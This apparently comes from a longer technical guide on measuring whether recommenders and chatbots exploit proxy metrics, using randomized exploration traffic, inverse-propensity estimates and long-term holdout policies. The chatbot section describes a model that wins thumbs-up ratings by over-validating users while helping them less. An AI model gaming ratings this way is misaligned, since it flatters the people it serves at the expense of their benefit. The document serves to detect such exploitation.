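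The ordinary logs were more accurate about the order of the categories. Seven of the ten most-watched categories in the random data were also in the top ten in the ordinary logs. But adjusting for how much each person usually watches removed only 21% of the error in the differences between categories. Ordinary logs may therefore rank patterns roughly, but they are poor evidence that a dominant pattern beats its alternatives by a few points.

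### How exploration traffic works

Exploration traffic is a small share of live requests that the system answers partly at random. Each of these requests goes through four steps:

1. The system lists the eligible alternatives, which are outputs that pass its safety and quality checks.
2. It picks one by chance instead of taking the one with the highest score.
3. It records the input, the alternatives, its choice and the probability of that choice.
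4. It records the proxy, such as a click, and the operator later measures the true outcome for the same request, or the closest affordable substitute.

Airbnb does most of this when it selects cover photos for its listings. Its system picks uniformly at random among the eligible photos 10% of the time and otherwise shows the one with the highest predicted click rate (Guy, Uguroglu and colleagues, 2026, *OptiCover*). With five eligible photos, the top-ranked one has a 92% chance of appearing and each of the others has a 2% chance. Pinterest uses a similar rule for the images and layouts of its ads, but *PinDCO* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) doesn't give the exploration rate.

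Netflix reserves a small fraction of its traffic for random choices among the images and previews that represent a title. In *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) consider the exact recorded probabilities of these choices the most important factor in making offline results track live ones. Randomizing a whole list of recommendations can badly degrade the user's experience, so the system in *ACT* (2025) randomizes only a pair of candidates in prominent positions. These companies use the data mainly to train and evaluate models. To test for exploitation, an operator also needs the true outcome, as described in the second half of step 4.

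The recorded probability has to be the one the system used. *An Unbiased Data Collection and Content Exploitation/Exploration Strategy for Personalization* (Hong and Boz, 2016) describes a method for Yahoo's French home page that was meant to pick articles in proportion to their estimated click rates. To save computation, the method multiplied each rate by a random number between 0 and 1 and kept the articles with the highest products, which only approximates proportional selection. If the system picks one of two articles with click rates of 2% and 1%, the shortcut picks the second 25% of the time instead of 33%. An operator who recorded 33% would undervalue that article by a quarter.

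### The inverse-propensity estimator

The recorded probability is also called a propensity. The inverse-propensity estimator uses it to estimate the average outcome if every request had received pattern a:

V(a) = (1/n) Σ_i 1[a_i = a] · r_i / p_i

Here n is the number of requests, a_i is the pattern shown for request i, r_i is the outcome and p_i is the recorded probability. The term 1[a_i = a] is 1 if request i received pattern a and 0 otherwise. A request on which the pattern had probability p contributes r/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average contribution is r, and the estimate is right on average.

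Suppose a site receives 1,000 requests for health headlines and 1,000 for politics headlines. It shows a summary with probability 5% for health and 50% for politics. Summaries satisfy 40% of health readers and 80% of politics readers, so showing everyone a summary would satisfy 60%. The logs contain about 50 health summaries with 20 satisfied readers, and 500 politics summaries with 400 satisfied readers. The simple average is 420/550, or 76%, because the site mostly used summaries where they worked. The estimator gives

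(20/0.05 + 400/0.5) / 2,000 = (400 + 800) / 2,000 = 60%

This works only if every alternative has some chance of appearing. If the site never showed summaries for health stories, the health term would be zero. The estimate would then fall to 40% no matter how much traffic the site had, as if summaries satisfied no health readers.

Small probabilities also make estimates noisy. A uniform choice among 1,000 items gives each item a probability of 0.001, so each outcome gets a weight of 1,000. A million such requests would show each item only about 1,000 times, so an estimated satisfaction rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. Comparing patterns takes much less traffic. If the system first picks one of 20 patterns at random and then an item within it, each pattern appears about 50,000 times in a million requests, and the margin falls to 0.4 points.

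Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, show how much the choice of probabilities matters. They simulated a choice among 10,000 possible recommendations and estimated the value of a policy that picks among the ten best. Choosing at random among the ten items with the highest predicted rewards gave as accurate an estimate with 1,000 observations as choosing uniformly among all 10,000 items did with 100,000 observations.

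However, that shortcut is risky when the predictions are suspect, because an operator who explores only the outputs that a faulty proxy rates highly will never test the ones it underrates. Douglas and colleagues prove that uniform choice has the smallest worst-case error when nothing is known about the rewards or the policy to be evaluated. They suggest practical compromises, such as a softmax rule, which favors high-scoring outputs but gives every output some chance. An operator testing for exploitation can use such a rule to choose outputs within each pattern and still give the patterns equal chances.

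### Why adaptive exploration is a poor substitute

Many live systems already explore with bandit algorithms, which try uncertain options and shift toward those that score well on the proxy metric. This raises the metric efficiently, but the resulting data can be poor for answering later questions.

Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, compared such algorithms on more than 500 datasets. They treated the labels in each dataset as possible actions and told the algorithm only the result of the action it chose. RegCB, which favors actions that could plausibly be the best, performed best overall. A greedy method that never explored on purpose came a close second. Epsilon-greedy, which sometimes picks uniformly at random, as Airbnb's system does, generally did worst of the main methods.

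The ranking was very different when Bietti and colleagues reused the logs to estimate how well a completely random policy would do, which they could also calculate exactly. Logs from epsilon-greedy gave good estimates, especially on datasets with at least 10,000 examples. Logs from the greedy method, RegCB and another efficient exploration algorithm gave poor estimates, because those algorithms had concentrated on a few promising actions and given others no chance of being chosen.

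A test for exploitation needs outcomes for patterns the system has abandoned. Evaluating a completely random policy has a similar requirement, though few operators want to evaluate one, and Bietti and colleagues use it only to represent arbitrary questions. A bandit that learns from clicks will explore less and less once its data clearly show that teasers get the most clicks, even if they leave readers dissatisfied. The exploration traffic should therefore keep a minimum probability for every pattern, no matter what the system has learned.

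### The two-outcome test

With this data, the operator can compare the dominant pattern with randomly chosen alternatives for the same type of input, using both the proxy and the true outcome:

| Dominant pattern on the proxy | Dominant pattern on the true outcome | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | Wins | Specialization or a general improvement |
| Wins | Ties or loses | Proxy exploitation |
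| Ties | Ties | Drift or another side effect of training |
| Loses | Any result | An outdated model or too little exploration |

The dominant pattern's results should also come from random choices, or from ordinary traffic weighted using the recorded probability of each choice. Otherwise the dominant pattern has an advantage because the system matches outputs to people and moments. That matching accounted for most of the extra viewing on Kuaishou.

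Suppose the news site has separate pages for health and politics. On 10% of visits to either page, it picks one of its four headline patterns at random and uses it for every headline on the page. The proxy is the share of visits with a click. To measure the true outcome, the site asks a random sample of visitors, including those who didn't click, whether the visit was worth their time. A teaser may attract different readers from a summary, so comparing only those who clicked would undo the randomization.

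The number of answers needed per pattern is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² · q(1 − q) / δ²

where q is the satisfaction rate and δ is the difference to detect. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. For a two-point difference around 50% satisfaction, n is 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0004 = 9,800, or about 10,000 answers per pattern. A one-point difference would take four times as many.

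These are counts of answers, so if 5% of the visitors asked respond, the site must ask 200,000 visitors per pattern. Each pattern gets 2.5% of visits, so even if the site asks everyone in the exploration traffic, it needs 8 million visits to each page. A page with 500,000 visits a day would take 16 days. The site should also check that response rates are similar across patterns, since annoyed readers may leave without answering.

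Suppose the results for teasers and summaries are as follows, with 10,000 answers in each row:

| Page and pattern | Visits with a click | Visits worth the time |
|---|---|---|
| Health, teasers | 15% | 54% |
| Health, summaries | 11% | 51% |
| Politics, teasers | 12% | 48% |
| Politics, summaries | 9% | 51% |

On the health page, teasers do better than summaries on both outcomes, so their dominance there looks like specialization. On the politics page, they get more clicks but satisfy fewer visitors, by three percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.4), which is good evidence of exploitation. Pooling the two pages would hide this difference, because teasers and summaries would each satisfy 51% of visitors.

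Showing that two patterns perform equally well takes more data than showing that one is clearly worse. A confidence interval of plus or minus one percentage point requires about 19,000 answers per pattern, and a smaller study that finds no significant difference may have missed a real one.

In live tests, whole policies have also improved one outcome while worsening another. At Pinterest, a lightweight method of choosing ad images raised ad clicks by 1.49% but lowered successful sessions, those with actions such as a click or a save, by 0.24%. A larger ad can attract clicks while pushing other content down the page. The full system, which penalizes tall images, raised ad clicks by 3.09% and successful sessions by 0.04%. A pattern can therefore do harm elsewhere on the page, so the operator should measure the true outcome over the whole visit, not just for the randomized output.

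Airbnb's evidence is weaker. Choosing photos on its search page by predicted clicks raised the click rate by 0.32%. The number of people who booked rose by 0.075%, which was not statistically significant. Guy and colleagues conclude that the extra clicks mostly moved bookings from one listing to another. But the confidence interval for bookers ran from −0.14% to +0.29%, so the test can't rule out a gain almost as large as the gain in clicks.

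### What exploration costs

*Online Matching* (Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) describes a YouTube system for trying out new videos and gives some early figures for the engagement lost to exploration. Satisfied engagement fell by 0.16% when the system explored on 1% of traffic, and by 0.19% in a version that explored a larger collection on 2%. Yi and colleagues scale these losses down by the small share of traffic involved. If the losses were confined to that traffic, they amounted to about 0.002% and 0.004% of engagement across the service.

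Choosing uniformly at random would probably worsen recommendations more than YouTube's method did. The system explored only new videos that had passed safety and quality filters, and it showed one at a fixed position. It picked that video at random from the five with the highest optimistic estimates of reward, so viewers rarely saw something very unsuitable.

The proxy can also give a misleading estimate of the harm this kind of test does. On the invented politics page, showing summaries reduced clicks but left readers better off. The operator should also estimate harm from the true outcome, and stop the test early if an alternative clearly harms people.

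### Novelty, narrow pools and imperfect outcomes

Readers may like a summary partly because it is a change from hundreds of teasers. A summary could also do badly at first because readers have learned to look for teasers. The site can check for both effects by keeping some visitors on the same pattern for several weeks and comparing their early visits with later ones. The site needs a holdout policy to measure effects that take many months or that change what publishers and sellers supply.

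The alternatives may also come from a pool that has already narrowed. Airbnb adds some photos to its pool because they have high predicted engagement, and YouTube's system selects videos using a model trained on past behavior. A random draw from such a pool may compare a dominant pattern with close variants of it. Similarly, the site's headline writer may have shifted so far toward teasers that its summaries are now clumsy. Teasers would then do better on both outcomes, and the operator would mistake the result for specialization.

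It is therefore better to take some alternatives from an earlier release or from human editors. The system should also choose examples of every pattern in the same way, using either the best example of each or a random one. If it shows its best teaser against a randomly chosen summary, teasers may win because of how the examples were selected.

Satisfaction is also a proxy and, like a judge used to filter outputs, may share the first proxy's error. For example, if readers approve of headlines that flatter their political views, those headlines could score higher on both measures. On the politics page, the site could also test what readers learned from a story. If they were more satisfied with teasers but learned less, satisfaction would be a doubtful measure of benefit.

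Randomly chosen outputs can do harm in sensitive uses, such as medical advice or conversations about suicide. The operator should never include an answer known to be worse just to complete the comparison. Random choice is reasonable only among answers that experts consider acceptable and have no clear preference between. Otherwise, the experts can compare the answers without showing them to users, although this gives no evidence about what users would have done next.

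Filtering helps in ordinary uses too. When Guy and colleagues removed a check that photos really represented the property, 5.3 times as many unrepresentative photos got through. But a filter that relies on the suspect proxy will remove the alternatives the test needs.

### Random choice between chatbot drafts

A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so it could have answered the same request differently, even though it has no catalog of alternatives. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes recording one such unused answer for each request, along with its probability relative to that of the answer shown. The paper calls each request a micro experiment, because it involves one person and a pair of answers that nobody else may ever receive.

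The simplest version is to write two drafts, check that both are acceptable, and pick one with a fair coin toss. Suppose an operator suspects that a chatbot validates its users too much. The operator can compare validating answers with challenging ones, using only the requests where one draft was validating and the other challenging. Chance decided which draft each person saw, so the two groups should be alike even in ways the operator never recorded. Comparing all validating answers with all challenging ones would be misleading, since people who receive validation may be asking about different things.

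The operator then compares thumbs-up ratings, the proxy, with a later outcome, such as whether users say a week afterwards that the advice helped. If validating drafts get better ratings but help less, the chatbot is exploiting the ratings. For a coding assistant, the later outcome could be whether a change still works after a month.

Athey and colleagues point out that this measures the effect of a feature together with whatever accompanies it. If validating drafts are also shorter, some of the effect may come from their length. The combined effect is enough to decide whether the chatbot should give fewer validating answers of the kind it now writes, but not to identify which feature is overvalued in the ratings. To identify it, the operator could have an editor change one feature of a draft at a time and randomize between the versions.

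Narrowing makes useful pairs rare because most drafts are of the same kind. If 98% of a chatbot's drafts are validating, only 3.9% of independent pairs will contain one that is validating and one that isn't (2 × 0.98 × 0.02). Collecting 10,000 outcomes for each kind would then take about 510,000 requests, even if every user reported an outcome. The operator can make almost every pair useful by asking the model directly for one validating and one challenging draft. These drafts may be stiffer than the chatbot's usual answers, so reviewers should first check that the two kinds are equally accurate and well written.

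## Holdout policies as a test

An operator can measure the long-term effects of a policy by giving a randomly chosen group of users a holdout policy for months and comparing them with users of the current policy, on both the proxy and the true outcome. Randomizing individual outputs can show how people respond to a pattern immediately, but it can't show the effects of months of exposure. For example, a reader may click on her first fifty teasers and then gradually stop visiting the site.

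### What each kind of holdout isolates

| Holdout | How it differs from the current policy | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | It is an older release that no longer changes | The combined effect of every change since then |
| Policy without the suspect objective | It gets the same updates but does not optimize the suspect proxy | The effect of optimizing that proxy |
| Current policy with variety restored | It uses the same scores but limits repetition | The effect of the narrowing itself |

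A frozen policy also helps detect a mix shift. Its rules never change, so if its outputs narrow, the cause must be its inputs, including the catalog. Suppose the news site froze its March policy. By June, an epidemic has lowered the frozen policy's entropy from 1.85 to 1.50 bits, while the current policy's entropy has fallen to 0.85. The news accounts for 0.35 bits of the current policy's fall, and the changes in policy account for the other 0.65.

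A holdout policy that omits only the suspect objective is a more specific test. For ChatGPT's April 2025 update, this would have been a model with all the other changes but without the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A chronological holdout measures the value of the whole ranking system, not the effect of optimizing engagement alone. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that several platforms have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for years. Users in Twitter's group, which began in 2016, saw about 38% fewer posts a day. But the normal feeds also used measures of content quality, so the holdouts removed those too. When Facebook tried a chronological feed in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70%.

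Instagram's notification system illustrates how to restore variety. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) explains that models trained on engagement tended to favor the same authors and types of content. The company kept their scores but multiplied each one by

D = Π_i (1 − w_i p_i)

where p_i is 1 if the notification resembles a recent one in respect i, such as its author, and 0 otherwise. The weight w_i sets the size of the penalty. With weights of 0.3 for author and 0.2 for type, a notification that repeats both keeps 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of its score. People received fewer notifications and clicked on a larger share of them. That is weak evidence of a benefit, because the click rate can rise simply when a system stops sending the notifications people were least likely to open. An operator could run the same ranker with and without the penalty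 for a year and compare how many people turn notifications off.

### Why users stay in one group for months

The operator has to assign each user to one policy because a person's trust and habits carry over from one visit to the next. If the news site chose a policy at random for each visit, readers who had grown tired of teasers would probably click less under both policies, and the comparison would not show the harm.

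Such effects also take time to develop. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that final size exponentially, a two-week test captures only a little over a quarter of it, while a six-month test captures 98%.

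Pandora, an internet radio service, ran one of the longest published tests. It varied the number of ads for almost 35 million listeners and kept each person in the same group for 21 months (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). It assigned new listeners to groups at random as they signed up. More ads reduced listening, and the effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have found. In a later Pandora experiment (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2025), paid subscriptions leveled off within six months, but listening took more than a year to do so. An operator who ended the test when subscriptions leveled off would have misjudged the effect on listening.

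Changes in the gap between the groups also help distinguish an exploit from specialization. If an exploit wears users down, the current policy's lead on the proxy should shrink as people learn to ignore the pattern or leave, while its deficit on the true outcome grows. If the system has specialized, its lead on the true outcome should last.

A shrinking lead on the proxy is weak evidence by itself, because novelty also wears off. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Pinterest test in which badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but only 2.5% later. A growing lead can mean that the current policy is improving or that the holdout is becoming outdated.

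The operator should measure the proxy per assigned user, not per visit. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people put more effort into refining their queries but gradually came back less often. An operator who measured only queries per visit could have mistaken this for growing engagement.

### Long tests that reversed short ones

Facebook removed several measures of content quality from the ranking formula for a randomly chosen group of users. Removing the terms aimed at clickbait and "adsfarm" content had the largest effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that after one month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than other users.

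Weaker protection against clickbait raised engagement at first and lowered it later, which is close to what a holdout should reveal about an exploited proxy. But Cunningham and colleagues take the two-year result from a 2023 book and don't give its size. They also report no measure of diversity, and long-term activity is itself only a proxy.

In other tests, usage fell at first and later rose. YouTube demoted videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the holdout group's after three months. Facebook began sending some users only the most relevant notifications. According to Sigerson and colleagues, those users spent less time on Facebook at first but more than the control group after a year. In a live test of recommended shows described in *Impatient Bandits* (2025), an algorithm optimized for long-term listening increased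 active days over 60 days by 7% per recommendation shown, but slightly reduced the number of shows people discovered.

Google developed a way to separate changes in users from changes in what they see. Suppose extra ads raise clicks by 5% immediately, but people gradually become 8% less willing to click on any ad. Clicks then end up 3.4% lower, because 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966. The 8% is hard to measure directly because the immediate effect also varies with the season and other changes to the system.

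*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two solutions. One is a post-period, in which both groups get the same treatment after months of different treatment, so any remaining difference in behavior comes from what they experienced earlier. The other gives results while the test is still running. Each day, Google randomly picked some browsers that otherwise received the usual ads, gave them the new treatment for that day only, and compared them with browsers that had received it for months. Both groups saw the same kind of page that day, so a difference in clicks reflected their earlier treatment.

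*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) explains the change in people's willingness to click by the quality of the ads they had previously seen or clicked on. Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business.

After several months, the news site could run a post-period in which both groups see identical headlines. If readers who had received mostly teasers clicked on these headlines less than the other group did, the teasers would have changed how they respond. The headlines have to be identical because a personalized policy would treat the groups differently based on their histories.

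Reversals appear to be rare. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually have the same sign, and that publications overstate reversals because reversals are more interesting. But they named changes to content quality signals as one of the exceptions, and a suspected exploit is likely to involve content quality. Teams also tend to stop tests with very bad early results, so there is less long-term evidence about harmful changes than about good ones.

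### Splitting users and catalog together

Assigning users to separate groups is not enough when a policy affects a catalog that everyone shares. Suppose 5% of a video app's users see more new videos, and some of those videos become popular. The recommender can then recommend them to everyone else, so both groups benefit and the test shows no difference. A group that small probably couldn't explore the whole catalog either.

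Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved this by splitting both users and videos into experiment arms on a short-video platform with billions of users. Each arm might get 5% of users and 5% of videos, and its users see only that arm's videos. A creator's videos often all go to the same arm, so that one creator's success does not affect both arms.

The control arm used the ordinary recommender. The exploring arm used it too, but reserved some slots for videos that were new or had received few positive interactions. Once a video had received enough of these, it could no longer appear in the reserved slots, and Su and colleagues counted only its later interactions. The table gives the change in the number of videos that passed each threshold:

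| Positive interactions required | Period | Change from exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The three-month gain was about as large for major hits as for moderately popular videos, so exploration did not just promote niche material. The seven-day gap between the arms widened during the test. Su and colleagues attribute this to creators in the exploring arm making more videos that succeeded, a response that an ordinary test would have missed. Yi and colleagues used the same joint split at YouTube to measure how their exploration system affected the catalog.

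In a separate experiment, Su and colleagues tested whether a smaller catalog makes users worse off. For four weeks, each arm received 5% of traffic and ran the same recommender, but in the treatment arms the system hid a random share of the catalog from each user. The hidden videos stayed the same for each user but differed between users, so no video disappeared for everyone. The system also gathered extra candidates so that the ranking model still scored the usual number.

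The outcome was the number of satisfied daily users, estimated from a model's predictions of how people would answer a satisfaction survey. This number fell significantly, and the loss grew over the four weeks. The loss was roughly proportional to the drop in the number of videos that could attract an audience.

This is good evidence that reducing variety can harm users and that a short test would understate the harm. It is not evidence of proxy exploitation, because a recommender with a perfectly accurate proxy would also do worse with fewer good videos to choose from. The system also removed videos at random, so hiding 20% of the catalog would remove about a fifth of each person's favorites. A recommender that specialized by dropping the 20% a user would never watch would do that user almost no harm.

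Su and colleagues conclude that exploration benefits users by enlarging the supply of successful videos. That is plausible, but it combines results from two experiments, and users may gain less from added videos than they lose when videos are removed. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit could level off as the catalog grows.

Ordinary user-level tests can still detect effects on users. In a six-week test with 0.3% of traffic in each arm, a different exploration method increased the number of satisfied daily users and raised the number of topics people responded to positively by 1.25%. In a joint split, the same method raised the number of videos passing the seven-day thresholds by 5% to 6%.

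### Sources of error

A frozen policy gets worse as the world changes. A news ranker frozen in March may have no data on the names in June's stories, so the current policy will probably look better even if it has begun to exploit its proxy. The operator can reduce this problem by freezing the objective and rules while retraining the model on recent data. Freezing a new policy every few months also helps. The difference between holdouts from January and April reflects the changes made between those dates, although the January holdout may also have decayed more.

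The groups can also influence each other. If 99% of readers get a policy that favors teasers, writers will produce more teasers, and the holdout will have fewer good summaries to show. This makes the policies look more alike than they would if each served everyone. Splitting both readers and writers between the policies can reduce the problem, as can assigning whole countries or communities whose members mostly read the same material to a single policy.

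Shared training data cause a similar problem, which Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They analyzed a test in which a large recommender promoted recent content in some countries but not others. Untreated countries whose viewing had overlapped more with that of the treated countries engaged more with the promoted content, which suggests that the recommender had learned from users in the treated countries.

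Such sharing can make the worse policy appear better. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, compare a greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the best results so far, with algorithms that also explore. Alone, the greedy algorithm may settle on a poor option, so its losses grow in proportion to time. When it can learn from an exploring algorithm's data, its total loss stays below a fixed limit. It then appears better than the exploring algorithm because it uses that algorithm's discoveries without taking the losses of exploring. Sharing data does not change which algorithm appears better if the worse one's flaw is exploring too much.

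For example, a narrow policy might satisfy 60% of users if it served everyone, and a varied policy 65%. If the two ran side by side, the narrow policy might use the varied policy's discoveries to satisfy 67%. An operator who then gave it all the traffic would see satisfaction drop to 60%. Li and colleagues suggest increasing the apparent winner's share of traffic in steps and watching the average across both groups. If the average falls, the apparent winner is probably the wrong choice. Their theory assumes that the algorithms learn from the outcome being compared, so it does not cover errors in a proxy.

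Training each policy only on its own group's data stops the policies from sharing data but can create another bias, because a holdout with 1% of users would have far less data than the current policy. A fairer comparison uses a copy of the current policy trained on data from a separate 1% of users, leaving out the other 98%.

Separate data can also help explain why variety matters. Su and colleagues trained one model on logs from an exploring recommender and another on ordinary logs, then ran each in the same recommender without exploration. The model trained on the exploration logs satisfied more users, and its advantage grew over three months. Narrowing may therefore do harm partly because the system learns less about what people want.

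If more users leave one group than the other, surveying only those who remain can reverse the result. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 people. In the holdout, 900 stay and 540 of them are satisfied, or 60%. Under the current policy, 700 stay and 455 of them are satisfied, or 65%. The current policy does better among those who stayed, but only 45.5% of its original users stayed and were satisfied, compared with 54% in the holdout. The operator should report results for everyone originally assigned and survey some of those who left, since people may leave for reasons unrelated to the service.

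Holdouts also have to be fairly large. About half of the news site's readers still visit after six months. To detect a difference of half a percentage point in that share, the site needs about 157,000 people in each of two equal groups, or about 78,000 in the holdout if it compares them with all its other readers. Real effects may be smaller still. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a two-month holdout without the filters that normally removed outdated items. Compared with users in the holdout, users with the filters had feeds that were 0.13% more diverse, showed 0.26% more positive engagement and dismissed items at a 0.16% lower rate.

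If one policy is better, users on the other get worse service during the test, whether they are in the holdout or on the current policy. The operator should keep the holdout no larger than necessary and give both groups the same safety fixes.

### Interpreting the results

The following table assumes the operator has dealt with these sources of error. A mix shift from outside affects all groups equally. In the table, "both outcomes" refers to the proxy and the true outcome, measured over everyone assigned to the group.

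| Result | Specialization | Exploitation | Mix shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current and frozen policies narrow equally | Unlikely cause | Unlikely cause | Likely cause, from outside |
| Only the current policy narrows, and it keeps a lead on both outcomes | Likely | Unlikely overall, but possible for some users | Unlikely from outside |
| Only the current policy narrows, and it leads on the proxy but trails on the true outcome | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely from outside |
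| The current policy's lead on the proxy shrinks while its deficit on the true outcome grows | Unlikely | Likely, with users tiring of the pattern or leaving | Possible, as a result of departures |
| Removing the suspect objective lowers the proxy but raises the true outcome | Unlikely | Strong evidence | Cannot explain the difference |
| Restoring variety lowers both outcomes | Likely | Unlikely for the patterns it displaced | Cannot explain the difference |
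| Restoring variety raises the true outcome | Unlikely | Possible, but so is an accidental loss of good alternatives | Cannot explain the difference |
| Users of the current policy begin to ask for different things from holdout users | Possible | Possible | Present, and caused by the policy |
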